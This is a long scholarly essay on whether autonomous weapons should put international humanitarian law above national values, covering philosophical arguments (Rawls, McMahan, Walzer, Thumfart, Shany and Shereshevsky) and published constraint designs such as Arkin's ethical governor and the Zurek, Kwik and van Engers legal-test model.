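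Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers need principles that are fair to people who disagree about morality, and that they can find these without discovering which morality is true. He discussed three ways to do so.

The most direct route is to start from human rights, which people from many traditions already endorse. For the drone, this leads back to IHL. Human rights law forbids killing people "arbitrarily", and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that IHL determines which killings are arbitrary in the conduct of hostilities. So human rights add little to the choice between the bomb and the missile, although they matter a great deal outside armed conflict.

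Another way is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be, so they can't favour themselves. Suppose 100 civilians are near the convoy, and the convoy may later endanger 400 soldiers.

| Option | Risk of death for each civilian | Risk of death for each soldier | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 6% | 0.025% | 6.1 |
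| Small missile | 1% | 0.15% | 1.6 |
| Hold fire | 0% | 0.5% | 2 |

Someone with an equal chance of being any of these 500 people would choose the missile, which causes the fewest deaths. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would be more cautious and judge each option by its worst position. They would then hold fire, because that limits the highest risk anyone faces to 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Both ways of choosing rule out the bomb, but the veil doesn't settle whether to fire the missile or hold fire.

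The answer also depends on who is behind the veil. The table leaves out the enemy soldiers in the convoy. If stopping the convoy kills even one of them, the missile's total rises from 1.6 to 2.3, and the person with equal chances would hold fire too. IHL gives those soldiers no such protection unless they are wounded or surrendering. A defender of the missile would have to add one of two respectable arguments that the veil alone doesn't supply: that the soldiers have lost their claim to equal treatment by fighting, or that a general rule of holding fire would encourage armies to park beside hospitals.

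Gabriel's remaining option is to combine people's actual views, for instance through voting, which could also produce numerical weights. The result depends on who votes. Based on the Red Cross figures, respondents in conflict-affected countries would easily pass a ban on attacks in towns where many civilians will die, while those in Switzerland and the five permanent Security Council members would split about evenly.

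In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) arrange values in three layers, with universal values at the top, national and industry values in the middle, and the values of particular organisations at the bottom. Each layer constrains the ones below it, so IHL would rank above a national ethics code if it belongs in the top layer. But Zeng and colleagues accept that no unified framework of values yet exists, so somebody still has to decide what the top layer contains.

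### Agreement between democracies and dictatorships

In *The democratic offset*, Thumfart (2023) argues that much of the apparent agreement on AI ethics is an illusion. He criticizes a paper by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that condensed six sets of AI principles into five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Floridi has said that the European Union, the OECD and China have converged on very similar principles. Thumfart also criticizes a survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues that includes Chinese government documents. He objects that neither paper mentions the surveillance of Xinjiang, the mass collection of DNA in Tibet or Chinese censorship.

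Thumfart argues that those who believe in convergence face a dilemma. Either China's leaders don't mean what they sign, and the agreement isn't real, or they can sincerely accept the principles, which must then conflict with human rights and democracy. He describes his position as a radical form of value pluralism, but it is far from Berlin's, because he regards democratic values as ethical and authoritarian norms as unethical.

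His argument works well against short lists of abstract nouns but less well against IHL. "Justice" can mean almost anything, so two governments can endorse it without changing their weapons. The Soviet Union and the Western democracies negotiated the Geneva Conventions together in 1949. The rules are specific enough for each side to identify the other's violations, and they bind even a state that signs insincerely. The surveys also give democracies little reason for confidence in their own citizens, since all four publics surveyed by Dill and colleagues live in democracies.

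Thumfart's stronger argument is that the value of "meaningful human control", which many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons require, depends on whether the person in control can refuse an order. Customary IHL includes a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, but an officer who expects prison or worse for refusing adds little protection for civilians, even if a treaty counts that officer as a human in control. Thumfart wants states to build legal restraints into military AI so that it blocks illegal commands, and to open decisions about such systems to public debate. The restraints would help most under governments that punish disobedience, but those governments are also the least likely to install them.

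### African freedom ethics and the choice of law

Agreement on IHL may also be incomplete because many peoples had little part in making it. Chengeta and Manyatera (2026), writing in Zimbabwe's Midlands State University Law Review, argue from African "freedom ethics", which centres on freedom from domination. They contend that autonomous weapons should be judged by human rights law and the law on when states may go to war, not by IHL alone.

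States have disagreed about which law should govern autonomous weapons since early in the UN talks. The discussion began in the Human Rights Council in 2013, after a report by the South African lawyer Christof Heyns. Some states soon argued for moving it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an IHL-focused treaty under which the UN expert group meets. In December 2021 several states objected to including human rights law in the group's report, because the convention covers only armed conflict. Chengeta and Manyatera name the United States, Britain, France, Switzerland and Russia among the states that want to judge the weapons' acceptability by IHL.

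They consider this unfair because of how the law was made. Twelve European countries negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and few African nations took part in the conference of 1949. Colonial powers set the divisions between the bodies of law, and formerly colonised peoples must now express their objections within those divisions. The African Group at the UN said in 2018 that autonomous weapons were inconsistent with ubuntu, an African ethic which holds that people owe their humanity to their relations with others. If IHL is the only test, that objection has no obvious place in the discussion.

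The history is less one-sided for the targeting rules. Newly independent states helped negotiate Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, and they secured an article that treats wars against colonial domination and racist regimes as international conflicts. The United States objected to this article because of how it treated non-state actors. A law's origins also can't show that its content is wrong, and the rule of distinction protects a hospital in Sudan as much as one in Switzerland, regardless of who drafted the rule.

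There is good reason to keep the law on starting wars separate from the law on fighting them. If the rules of conduct depended on whose cause was just, each side would claim that its own was and deny protection to the other's civilians. But Chengeta and Manyatera are asking which weapons the world should accept, and the separation matters much less for that question. A drone that attacks the convoy lawfully under IHL may still be serving an invasion that violates the UN Charter. If machines make invasions easier, the states most likely to suffer can reasonably raise that concern before anyone builds the machines, but IHL gives them no way to do so.

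Chengeta and Manyatera think domination is wrong everywhere, so their argument isn't relativist. They want the shared standard to reflect that view and don't ask for a separate African one. They suggest that some autonomous weapons might be illegal because they make aggression easier. This is harder to accept as it stands, because long-range missiles and cargo aircraft make aggression easier too and, as Thumfart points out, autonomous weapons may be especially useful for defence. A ban on this ground would need evidence that they help invaders more than the people resisting them.

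## Should the law come first?

Chengeta and Manyatera doubt that IHL alone is a fair test for autonomous weapons. A state that builds such a weapon must still decide whether the weapon should put IHL above the state's own values. Under treaty law, IHL comes first, because no state may use its internal rules to excuse a breach. That rule settles the legal question, but it doesn't explain why a state morally ought to put the law first.

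### Four reasons to put the law first

One reason to put the law first is that IHL is public and enemies share it. A soldier can surrender because both armies know what raised hands mean, and a doctor can paint a red cross on a hospital roof knowing that the other side's pilots learned the same symbol. National values are rarely public or shared in this way. Armies usually keep their rules of engagement secret, and most public knowledge of American and Israeli casualty limits came from leaks and retired officers.

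But states agree more on the words of the law than on how to apply them. Governments can all read the word "excessive" in the treaty without being able to see the value of V in each other's software, the number of civilian deaths each would accept to be certain of stopping the convoy. Enemies can also share a bad rule. In the Hostages Case of 1948, the American tribunal at Nuremberg held that an occupying army could, as a last resort and under certain conditions, shoot hostages to keep a population peaceful. The Fourth Geneva Convention banned hostage-taking the following year. A machine that followed the law perfectly in 1948 could therefore have shot hostages, which nearly everyone now regards as murder.

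Shared rules also make conduct predictable, which matters a great deal to people deciding where to shelter. But any rule that a state publishes and follows does the same. A ban on firing within 500 metres of a hospital is easier to predict than proportionality, which depends on a forecast of military advantage that no civilian can see. Such a ban also gives the enemy a reason to park beside hospitals. IHL partly addresses this by forbidding armies to shelter behind hospitals and by allowing a hospital to lose its protection, after a warning, if soldiers fire from it. A national rule without similar exceptions may put patients in more danger.

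The law also matters for assigning blame. If a drone unlawfully bombs the apartment block, a prosecutor can charge the commander who launched it under rules that foreign and international courts also apply, whereas no court outside the attacking state will try anyone for breaching that state's ethics code. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability. Russia, in a 2024 submission to the UN, also placed responsibility on the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use.

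However, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia holds that each state has the sovereign right to decide how to enforce that responsibility. Under that view, the state whose drone hit the block would investigate itself. The argument from blame is also weaker for proportionality than for distinction, since no court has convicted a commander over the number of deaths alone. A state can also punish breaches of its own rules, for example by court-martialling an officer who ignores rules of engagement stricter than IHL.

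The best of the four arguments concerns bias. John Locke thought it unreasonable for people to be judges in their own cases, because self-love makes them partial. A government deciding how many foreigners it may kill to protect its own soldiers is in that position, because it gains whenever the limit is loosened, while the foreigners face more danger.

But a state also interprets IHL in its own case. It reviews its own weapons, and Russia stresses in its submission that states have no obligation to publish the results. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). A state can easily conclude that it acted in good faith. Still, other governments and courts can challenge its reading of a treaty in terms it has accepted, which is much harder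 to do with its values.

The argument from bias also applies only when a state's values are looser than the law. A state that holds fire near the hospital when IHL would allow the missile gives up an advantage, so there is no reason to distrust its judgment as self-serving. Its extra restraint also does not stop enemy soldiers from surrendering or prosecutors from charging war crimes. These arguments therefore support treating the law as a minimum, with national values free to add restrictions but not to remove them.

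Some philosophers go further and claim that soldiers should defer to IHL completely. They can draw on Joseph Raz's account of authority, which holds that people should obey an authority if doing so makes them more likely to act on the reasons they actually have. A frightened twenty-year-old soldier with poor information probably does better by following the rules. The argument is weaker for the people who write a drone's software, who are neither frightened nor hurried, though they know much less than a soldier would about any particular target. Finlay, in *Justification and Legitimacy at War*, rejects complete deference even for soldiers, because they risk doing wrong if they refuse any moral guidance about whether to do what the law permits.

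### Equal permissions in unequal causes

IHL gives soldiers on both sides the same permissions and prohibitions, whoever started the war. Lazar, in *The Morality and Law of War*, calls this the legal equality of combatants.

McMahan, in *Laws of War*, argues that the equal legal right of soldiers on both sides to fight has no counterpart in morality. Outside war, an armed robber who shoots a guard can't plead self-defence, even if the guard drew first, because the robber is responsible for the danger. People normally become liable to attack through something they have done. Soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. Invaders therefore wrong them by killing them, even if the invaders observe every rule of IHL.

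McMahan considers several defences of equality between soldiers. One is that soldiers consent to being attacked by putting on a uniform, much as boxers consent to being hit. He replies with the example of a young Pole who enlists when the Nazis invade. The Pole accepts a convention that draws fire away from civilians, but it would be absurd to think he gives the Nazis permission to kill him. Another defence is that people may kill anyone who threatens them, but that would let a robber shoot a guard who threatens him. Others say that wars are fights between states and that soldiers are only their instruments. McMahan objects that this would make an abstract state, or a handful of German leaders, solely responsible for millions of wrongful killings.

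The remaining defence of equal rules for both sides is that they have the best consequences. McMahan rejects this as an account of morality, because war differs from other violence mainly in scale and he sees no reason why ordinary principles should stop applying to it. He accepts it, for now, as an argument about what the law should be, because most soldiers believe their own side is right. Invaders would therefore claim any permission the law reserved for defenders, and the law would no longer restrain them. He concludes that the law should permit some seriously wrong killings if forbidding them would lead to more wrongdoing.

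If the convoy belongs to a country under invasion and the drone to the invader, IHL allows the small missile just as it would if the roles were reversed. On McMahan's view, firing it wrongs the drivers as well as any civilians it kills. His argument implies that it is wrong to launch the drone at all, but it is no reason to change the legal rules in the drone's software.

He hopes that an international court will eventually rule on the justice of ongoing wars, which would make it easier to give the two sides different rights. A drone could act on such a ruling within minutes, but the state that lost the case would first have to send it the update.

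### Sparing someone the law allows you to kill

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a man jump out of an enemy trench and run along the parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was presumably carrying a message, and he was a lawful target because he was neither wounded nor surrendering. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Michael Walzer collected several stories of this kind in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

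In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if, for the sake of argument, such weapons can follow IHL as well as people do, or better. They think something would still be lost, because IHL permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and soldiers don't make every attack the law allows. Their shorter version of the argument, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, calls the most harm the law allows a "ceiling" and the harm armies actually do a "floor". A machine instructed to attack every lawful target it finds would raise actual harm to that ceiling.

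Shany and Shereshevsky's other argument concerns dignity. They think a dignified life includes the sense that one's fate isn't already fixed, and that a soldier who can still decide not to fire preserves this sense for both sides. Once a machine has replaced the soldier, neither the person who launched it nor the person it is about to kill can reasonably believe that things might turn out differently.

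They emphasise choice rather than compassion because soldiers also feel anger and hatred, and kill people they should have spared. Russia's submission goes further and lists operators' "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes", along with their errors and their mental or physical state, among the sources of harm that autonomous weapons can reduce. By that standard, Orwell's decision not to shoot a soldier who was holding up his trousers was a fault that a machine would correct.

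How much the loss matters depends partly on how much better the machine is. Suppose human crews find 1,000 enemy vehicles, spare 100, and hit 30 civilian vehicles by mistake. A machine attacks all 1,000 and hits only 10 civilian vehicles. It saves 20 civilian vehicles but destroys 100 more enemy ones, so it does better only if sparing one civilian vehicle counts for more than sparing five enemy vehicles. This comparison ignores what the spared enemy vehicles do next. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough improvement could justify the machine, but claim that the improvement has to be larger than the machine's supporters think.

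### Programming restraint

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument would be weaker if states programmed or ordered restraint, but they see few signs that states have concrete plans to do so. That seems too pessimistic, because armies already restrain their forces in simpler ways. The drone over the convoy attacks only inside marked zones, its rules of engagement can forbid it to fire near a hospital, and its commander can send it out with two missiles instead of ten.

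Child soldiers are the easier test case for programming a weapon to show more restraint than the law requires. IHL forbids recruiting children under fifteen, but on the usual reading a child who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack, as an adult would. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recalls a girl of about five or six who scouted his team's position in Afghanistan for the Taliban. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. Scharre believes the law would have allowed it, and that a robot built only to follow the law would have killed her.

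A state can foresee this case and program its machines not to fire at anyone who may be a child. The rule has drawbacks, since sensors will sometimes mistake a short adult for a child, and an enemy who learns of the rule may send more children to fight. But a drone can wait longer before firing than a soldier can, because it has nobody on board who could die if the child fires first.

Orwell's runner is a harder case, because no programmer would think to write an exception for a soldier holding up his trousers. Walzer's other examples include enemies who are bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun. A general rule against killing unarmed enemies who pose no immediate threat would cover them all, but it would also protect a general at his desk. In its 2009 guidance, the Red Cross tried to derive a similar restriction from IHL itself, a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets.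 Shany and Shereshevsky report that important states and commentators largely rejected it. A state could still adopt this duty for its own machines as a national value.

In a working paper for the final session of the UN expert group, the ICRC (2026) has since called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for limiting the others to objects that are military by nature. Under this rule, the drone could not attack the girl or the runner. It could attack an army truck carrying ammunition, but not a borrowed bread van with the same load, since the van is a military objective only because of its use. But the soldiers inside the army truck would still die without anyone having a chance to spare them.

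So programmed restraint can reduce the harm but can't restore the choice, because, as Shany and Shereshevsky point out, any mercy built into the machine would be programmed too. This part of their argument is less convincing. Armies have used landmines and artillery for generations, and neither a landmine nor a shell in flight can decide to spare someone. Shany and Shereshevsky also value the possibility that a soldier will spare someone on a whim. A programmer could imitate that by making the drone spare one target in ten at random. The outcome would be uncertain again, but hardly anyone would find it more dignified. The important part of Orwell's story seems to be that he recognised the man as someone like himself. That is close to compassion, so the point about anger and hatred applies again.

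They think their objection mostly doesn't apply to decision support systems, because a person can still decline to attack a recommended target, and even a constrained choice could be enough to preserve dignity. But it is hard to see how much dignity such a choice preserves when an officer spends 20 seconds on each name, as one reportedly did with Lavender.

### When national morality demands a breach

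In these cases, morality requires more restraint than IHL. Walzer also described a case in which morality might require less. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argued that a state may deliberately attack civilians in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill. The danger must be imminent and, like the enslavement or extermination of a people, far worse than an ordinary defeat.

Walzer's example of an exception to civilian immunity, which Rawls later adopted, is Britain's bombing of German cities while Britain stood alone. Bombers were then almost the only weapon Britain could use to strike Germany, and at night they could seldom hit anything smaller than a city. Walzer did not think the exception covered the later raids, which caused most of the civilian deaths. He also thought that leaders who attacked civilians in a real emergency would still be doing wrong and would have to bear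 the guilt. Finlay leaves room for a related exception, in which an authoritative leadership departs from civilian immunity in a principled way by designing a rule for a particular conflict.

Absolutists reply that Britain's desperation did not make German children any less innocent. The philosopher Tony Coady objects that Walzer's exception favours states. If saving a people from destruction justifies killing civilians, stateless groups can claim the exception too, and some terrorists do. The bombing also probably achieved too little to meet Walzer's own test, since German arms production kept rising until 1944.

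McMahan thinks morality might very occasionally allow an attack on civilians who bear heavy responsibility for an unjust war, but he objects that a legal permission would be "disastrous", because unjust combatants would claim it too, and probably more often. An exception for supreme emergencies has the same problem. Suppose that one war in a hundred involves a real emergency in which the government invokes the exception, and that a government invokes it wrongly in one in ten of the other 99. That makes about eleven claims, ten of them false. The exception is then worth having only if what it saves in the real emergency outweighs the civilians it kills in the ten false ones. It might, if it stopped a genocide, but nobody can rely on the government making the claim to know whether its emergency is real.

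The International Court of Justice came close to reading such an exception into the law in 1996, when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

No machine should decide for itself that a supreme emergency has begun. A drone's sensors detect trucks and buildings, which reveal very little about whether a nation is about to perish, and an enemy could feed it false reports. A locked setting that lifts the ban on attacking civilians, and that only a government's highest officials could use, would be less reckless but still a bad idea. Every aircraft would carry the setting, and the next government would inherit it. It would also remove the crews who might refuse the order, and their refusal would be most valuable in the ten false emergencies. Leaders could also more easily avoid the guilt that Walzer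 wanted them to feel, because they could tell themselves that the system already provided for the decision.

Leaving the permission out of the machine would delay a government in real danger without disarming it, since it could still use weapons that people operate. The delay would be useful whenever a government falsely claimed to face extermination. A defender of the setting could argue that a nation facing extermination has no time to rewrite its software, but Britain stood alone for about a year, which gave its cabinet plenty of time to deliberate.

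### The Martens clause

IHL itself appeals to morality through the Martens clause, which invokes humanity and public conscience where no treaty covers a case. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, introduced it at the Hague conference of 1899. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty specifically addresses them. A sceptic could answer that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already govern the use of every weapon, so there is no gap for the clause to fill.

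In a 2017 post on a blog run by the ICRC, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, described three readings of the clause. The last column applies them to the drone over the convoy.

| Reading | What the clause does | Possible effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Confirms that customary law still applies | None |
| Moderate | Helps lawyers interpret existing treaties | Supports a stricter reading of "feasible" precautions |
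| Broad | Is a source of law in its own right | Forbids the drone to choose its own targets |

Powerful states have usually preferred the narrow reading and human rights organisations the broad one. Sparrow objects that under the narrow reading, lawyers must look to custom to find out what public conscience requires, although the clause seems to list conscience as a separate source.

Critics of the broad reading say that nobody can determine what public conscience dictates. Sparrow agrees that polls can't settle it, because nobody can reliably survey the whole world, answers change with the wording of the question, and few respondents know much about the weapons. Experts aren't a safe guide either, since many come from the countries developing the weapons and have ties to the military. He proposes open debate, in which people have to give reasons that might persuade others. He calls the outcome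 of such a debate "the public conscience", to distinguish it from a sum of opinions, which he calls "the conscience of the public". He thinks this supports the broad reading, but he doesn't claim that the debate has already ruled out autonomous weapons.

His distinction gives campaigners a principled reason to disregard the polls on bombing Iran, because the respondents never had to defend their answers to anyone, least of all to Iranians. By the same reasoning, campaigners can't rely on polls that favour a ban.

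It is harder to say when a debate has reached a conclusion. The UN talks are probably the closest thing to a worldwide debate on these weapons. Varella reports that during one week in March 2026, the number of states that favoured starting negotiations on the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70. Yet the November conference gave no mandate to negotiate. In March the delegates had also held informal consultations without civil society, which falls short of the inclusive process Sparrow has in mind.

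Russia rejects the broad reading of the Martens clause. Its 2024 submission states that humanity, public conscience and human rights cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. Taken literally, this allows conscience to count as one reason among others. But in 2022 Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that Russia saw no basis in the clause or the rest of IHL for any special restrictions on autonomous weapons.

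Shany and Shereshevsky think the principle of humanity could support a legal requirement of human control. But they see a risk that if humanitarian lawyers derive new duties from a general principle, military lawyers could use the principle of military necessity to claim new freedoms, such as a freedom to attack a militant group's financial assets. They would prefer states to write a specific rule. The UN expert group's December draft repeated the Martens clause and added that states should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when they operate these weapons, but it did not specify whose ethics or how much regard is due.

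In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice called the Martens clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. If the clause was not enough to outlaw those, it is unlikely to outlaw a drone with a small missile. The moderate reading is the easiest to defend, because it gives the clause some legal effect without letting individual lawyers' consciences determine what is lawful.

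On any reading, the Martens Clause can only add protection, so a state can't use it to justify the large bomb or an exception for supreme emergencies. The clause also refers to the conscience of the public, not of a single government. A state that forbids its drones from firing near hospitals can offer its rule as evidence of what public conscience requires, but its enemies have no duty to follow the rule until many other states agree.

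## Writing the law into the machine as constraints

If IHL is a minimum that a state may add to but not subtract from, the natural way to build it into a weapon is as a filter. One part of the software proposes attacks, and another blocks any that break a rule. The state's own rules can then block further attacks but cannot restore one that the legal rules have blocked, so IHL has strict priority. A weighted sum of the two standards would not guarantee this minimum, because a large enough gain on one can make up for a loss on the other.

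Engineers and lawyers have proposed several filters of this kind since 2009. The proposals differ mainly in how much of the law they try to encode, and most exist only on paper or in simulation.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known filter is the ethical governor, a prototype that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. They built it with funding from the US Army Research Office and named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Their governor sits between the software that controls the aircraft and the hardware that releases its weapons. In their demonstration, the control software tried to attack every enemy it identified, so all the restraint came from the governor.

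The convoy beside the hospital is one of two scenarios in that demonstration. When the drone finds the convoy, the governor works through these steps:

1. It checks that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. It compares the sensors' certainty that these are enemy vehicles with a threshold set before the mission. Below the threshold the drone may not fire, though it could manoeuvre for a better view.
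3. It runs through the prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the rules of engagement, such as the ban on firing outside the marked zones. One violation is enough to block the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation to fire. Here the rules of engagement supply one: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." Without it, the drone would not fire.
5. It searches for a release point, starting with the most effective weapon. It rejects every point from which the blast would damage the hospital and estimates the harm from the others.
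6. It approves the least harmful of these points if the harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If not, it repeats the search with the next weapon. If no weapon passes, the drone holds fire.

The simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The search found a place to drop a GBU-12 where the blast would damage neither the hospital nor the apartment block but might kill anyone in the taxi, and the governor permitted the strike.

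The machine's default at every step is not to fire, so if a condition is unmet it holds fire, which the targeting rules always allow. But *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethical theory built in, points out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. On the illustrative figures for the convoy, an average of two soldiers die if the machine holds fire.

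Under the fourth step, the governor has no category for attacks that are allowed but optional. The drone fires only if the rules of engagement require it to. The targeting rules of IHL never require an attack, so every shot results from a national order, even though national rules rank below the law in this design. An obligation as broad as the one about convoys also removes the discretion that soldiers have, because the drone must attack whenever it can find a permitted way to do so.

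### What happens to a rule in translation

In the other scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack under a rule labeled "Laws of war". The rule's written description forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form, which the machine applies, forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. That is much stricter, because being near a monument doesn't make enemy soldiers immune from attack.

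In the hospital case, the convoy was also close to a protected building, but the governor blocked only the release points that would damage the building. The drone would have held fire if the engineers had written the hospital rule like the cemetery rule, and it might have attacked the funeral if they had done the reverse. A state could reasonably prefer either version, so the choice was one of policy, although the label made it look like law.

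The search for a weapon departs from the law in the other direction. Arkin and colleagues used invented figures for a small convoy, and some of those figures appear here.

| Weapon | Chance of stopping the convoy | Civilian casualty radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

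The published algorithm starts with the bomb and stops as soon as it finds an acceptable place to drop it. It never compares the bomb with the Hellfire missile, whose smaller blast might have spared the taxi. One Hellfire had only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the convoy, but the drone carried four, and if their chances are independent, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). That may or may not be a feasible alternative to the bomb, but the duty of precautions requires somebody to consider it. Likewise, on the illustrative figures, the governor would drop the large bomb if six expected deaths were acceptable, even though the small missile would cause only one expected death.

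The governor could easily be changed to search all the weapons before choosing one, but deciding how much harm is acceptable is much harder. The governor uses a grid that sets the most collateral damage allowed for each target, based on a military necessity score from 1 to 5: none for a 1, low for a 2, medium for a 3 or 4, and high for a 5. The convoy scored 2. Arkin and colleagues call the grid's values purely hypothetical, and the academics and officers whom De Wijze and colleagues questioned would presumably have filled it in very differently. Better AI can forecast more accurately how many civilians a bomb will kill, but it can't determine how many deaths are acceptable.

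### Where the state comes in

The state that operates the governor supplies the zones, the obligations to fire, the certainty threshold, the target scores and the grid. The zones only restrict the drone further, but a state could loosen the requirements of distinction or proportionality by changing the threshold or the grid, without changing any legal rule.

Arkin and colleagues considered the risk of tampering. Their governor keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, where any change needs special "two-key" permission, and the current mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. The two-key requirement ought to cover the threshold and the grid as well.

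The design also allows for human overrides. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that after an override, a message would go to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. Overriding an obligation to fire is harmless in law, since it only makes the drone hold back. Overriding a prohibition is riskier, because an officer in a hurry can switch the filter off just when it is needed. But if nobody could override the filter, nobody could correct its mistakes, such as protecting a tank that the sensors had taken for an ambulance. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion prototype that deals with the same problem before the mission, by advising operators about their responsibility.

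All of this ran only in simulation. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the scenarios gave the governor the information it needed in advance. The tests therefore show that it can reason from correct facts, but not whether a drone could collect them. Arkin and colleagues openly assumed that accurate target identification would become possible despite the fog of war. That assumption is easier to accept now than in 2009 because machine vision has improved greatly, although smoke, wreckage and deliberate deception still cause problems. It is unknown whether the Pentagon ever used the design. Arkin told Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback".

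### Does the law consist of rules a machine can follow?

Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow the law because they do it so easily. His paper *LAWS and the Law* (2024) identifies three difficulties: there are many kinds of laws, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation.

Schieman illustrates the first difficulty by comparing laws with computer commands. A command such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" specifies exactly when it applies and what to do. A moral rule such as "always treat people with respect" stands for countless more specific rules that nobody has written down. Laws fall in between. Some forbid, some require and some permit, and some are much more general than others. An operating system can need around 100 million lines of commands, even though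 its task is far better defined than a soldier's. Schieman also points out that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it required of them, an ability he thinks machines have mostly lacked.

The governor's rule about the cemetery contains the condition "TargetDiscriminated", which is either true or false. All the difficult judgments about distinction, such as when a bread van has become a military objective, are made before the governor receives that value.

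Schieman doesn't claim that these problems are insoluble, and current AI has weakened this objection more than any other. Language models can read a rule in ordinary English, apply it to a scene that no programmer foresaw and give reasons, though how reliably they do so under pressure has to be tested. A hard-coded prohibition always gives the same answer to the same facts, and a reviewer can read it. If a neural network interprets the rule instead, the filter handles context better but offers a weaker guarantee. The next model is meant to get both advantages by dividing the work.

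### A model with separate legal tests

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) starts from the targeting procedure that NATO commanders already use. In its model, one half of the system, which may use machine learning, recognises the situation, lists the possible attacks, predicts their results and rates them. The other half applies the legal tests as explicit formulas, so that an investigator can later see why an attack passed.

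The tests use two main variables, military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians and their property (IH). Both are averages over the possible results, weighted by probability. An option in the model is a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. A first filter removes options aimed at unlawful targets, and each remaining option must pass five tests:

- **Choice of target.** No other option offers the same advantage with less harm.
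- **Proportionality.** The ratio of harm to advantage, IH/MA, is no higher than a fixed number p.
- **Minimisation.** No other option has a lower ratio of harm to advantage.
- **The commander's goals.** The option meets minimum levels that the commander has set, for example for ground gained.
- **Treaties.** The option doesn't use a weapon that the state's treaties forbid in these circumstances.

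The system ranks the options that pass by military advantage. If none passes, it doesn't attack.

The same three researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, set out the formulas most clearly in an earlier paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. If the advantage of being certain to stop the convoy is set at 1, then p equals V, the number of civilian deaths a state would accept for that certainty, and the ratio of harm to advantage is about 6.3 for the large bomb and 1.4 for the small missile. With p at 10, both weapons are proportionate, but only the missile passes the minimisation test, so the drone fires it. Unlike the governor, the model compares the weapons with each other.

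The minimisation test leaves only one option unless two tie, so the final ranking by military advantage rarely affects the choice. The test also selects the option with the lowest ratio of expected deaths to chance of success, which may not be the one that causes the least harm. A smaller warhead with a 0.3 chance of success and 0.5 expected deaths has a ratio of about 1.7. The drone would still choose the missile, which has a lower ratio but kills twice as many people on average. This is defensible, because precautions have to be feasible and the smaller warhead usually fails, but it is one of several readings of the duty.

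The tests can also combine to rule out every option. Suppose the commander's goals require at least a 0.9 chance of stopping the convoy. The missile fails that test. The bomb fails the minimisation test because the missile, though already ruled out, has a better ratio. The drone therefore holds fire. An engineer could change this by applying the minimisation test only to options that meet the commander's goals, and the drone would then drop the bomb. Applying the test to all options is safer, because otherwise any commander could get round the duty of precautions by setting a goal that only the most destructive weapon can meet.

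The 2023 paper also has an error in its proportionality formula. As printed, the formula permits an attack when the military advantage is no greater than p times the level of civilian welfare, which would make a more valuable target harder to attack lawfully. The earlier paper has the inequality the right way round. Readers can correct such an error, but a weapon would apply it as written, so legal reviewers need to read the formulas as well as the description of what they are supposed to do.

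Kwik and colleagues treat IHL as a universal minimum to which each state can add its own ethics and policies. In the 2023 model, these additions fit naturally in the test of the commander's goals, because a commander can set a minimum for civilian welfare as well as for advantage. A ban on strikes expected to kill any civilians would go there and block the missile. Like a national rule in the governor, the ban could only remove options.

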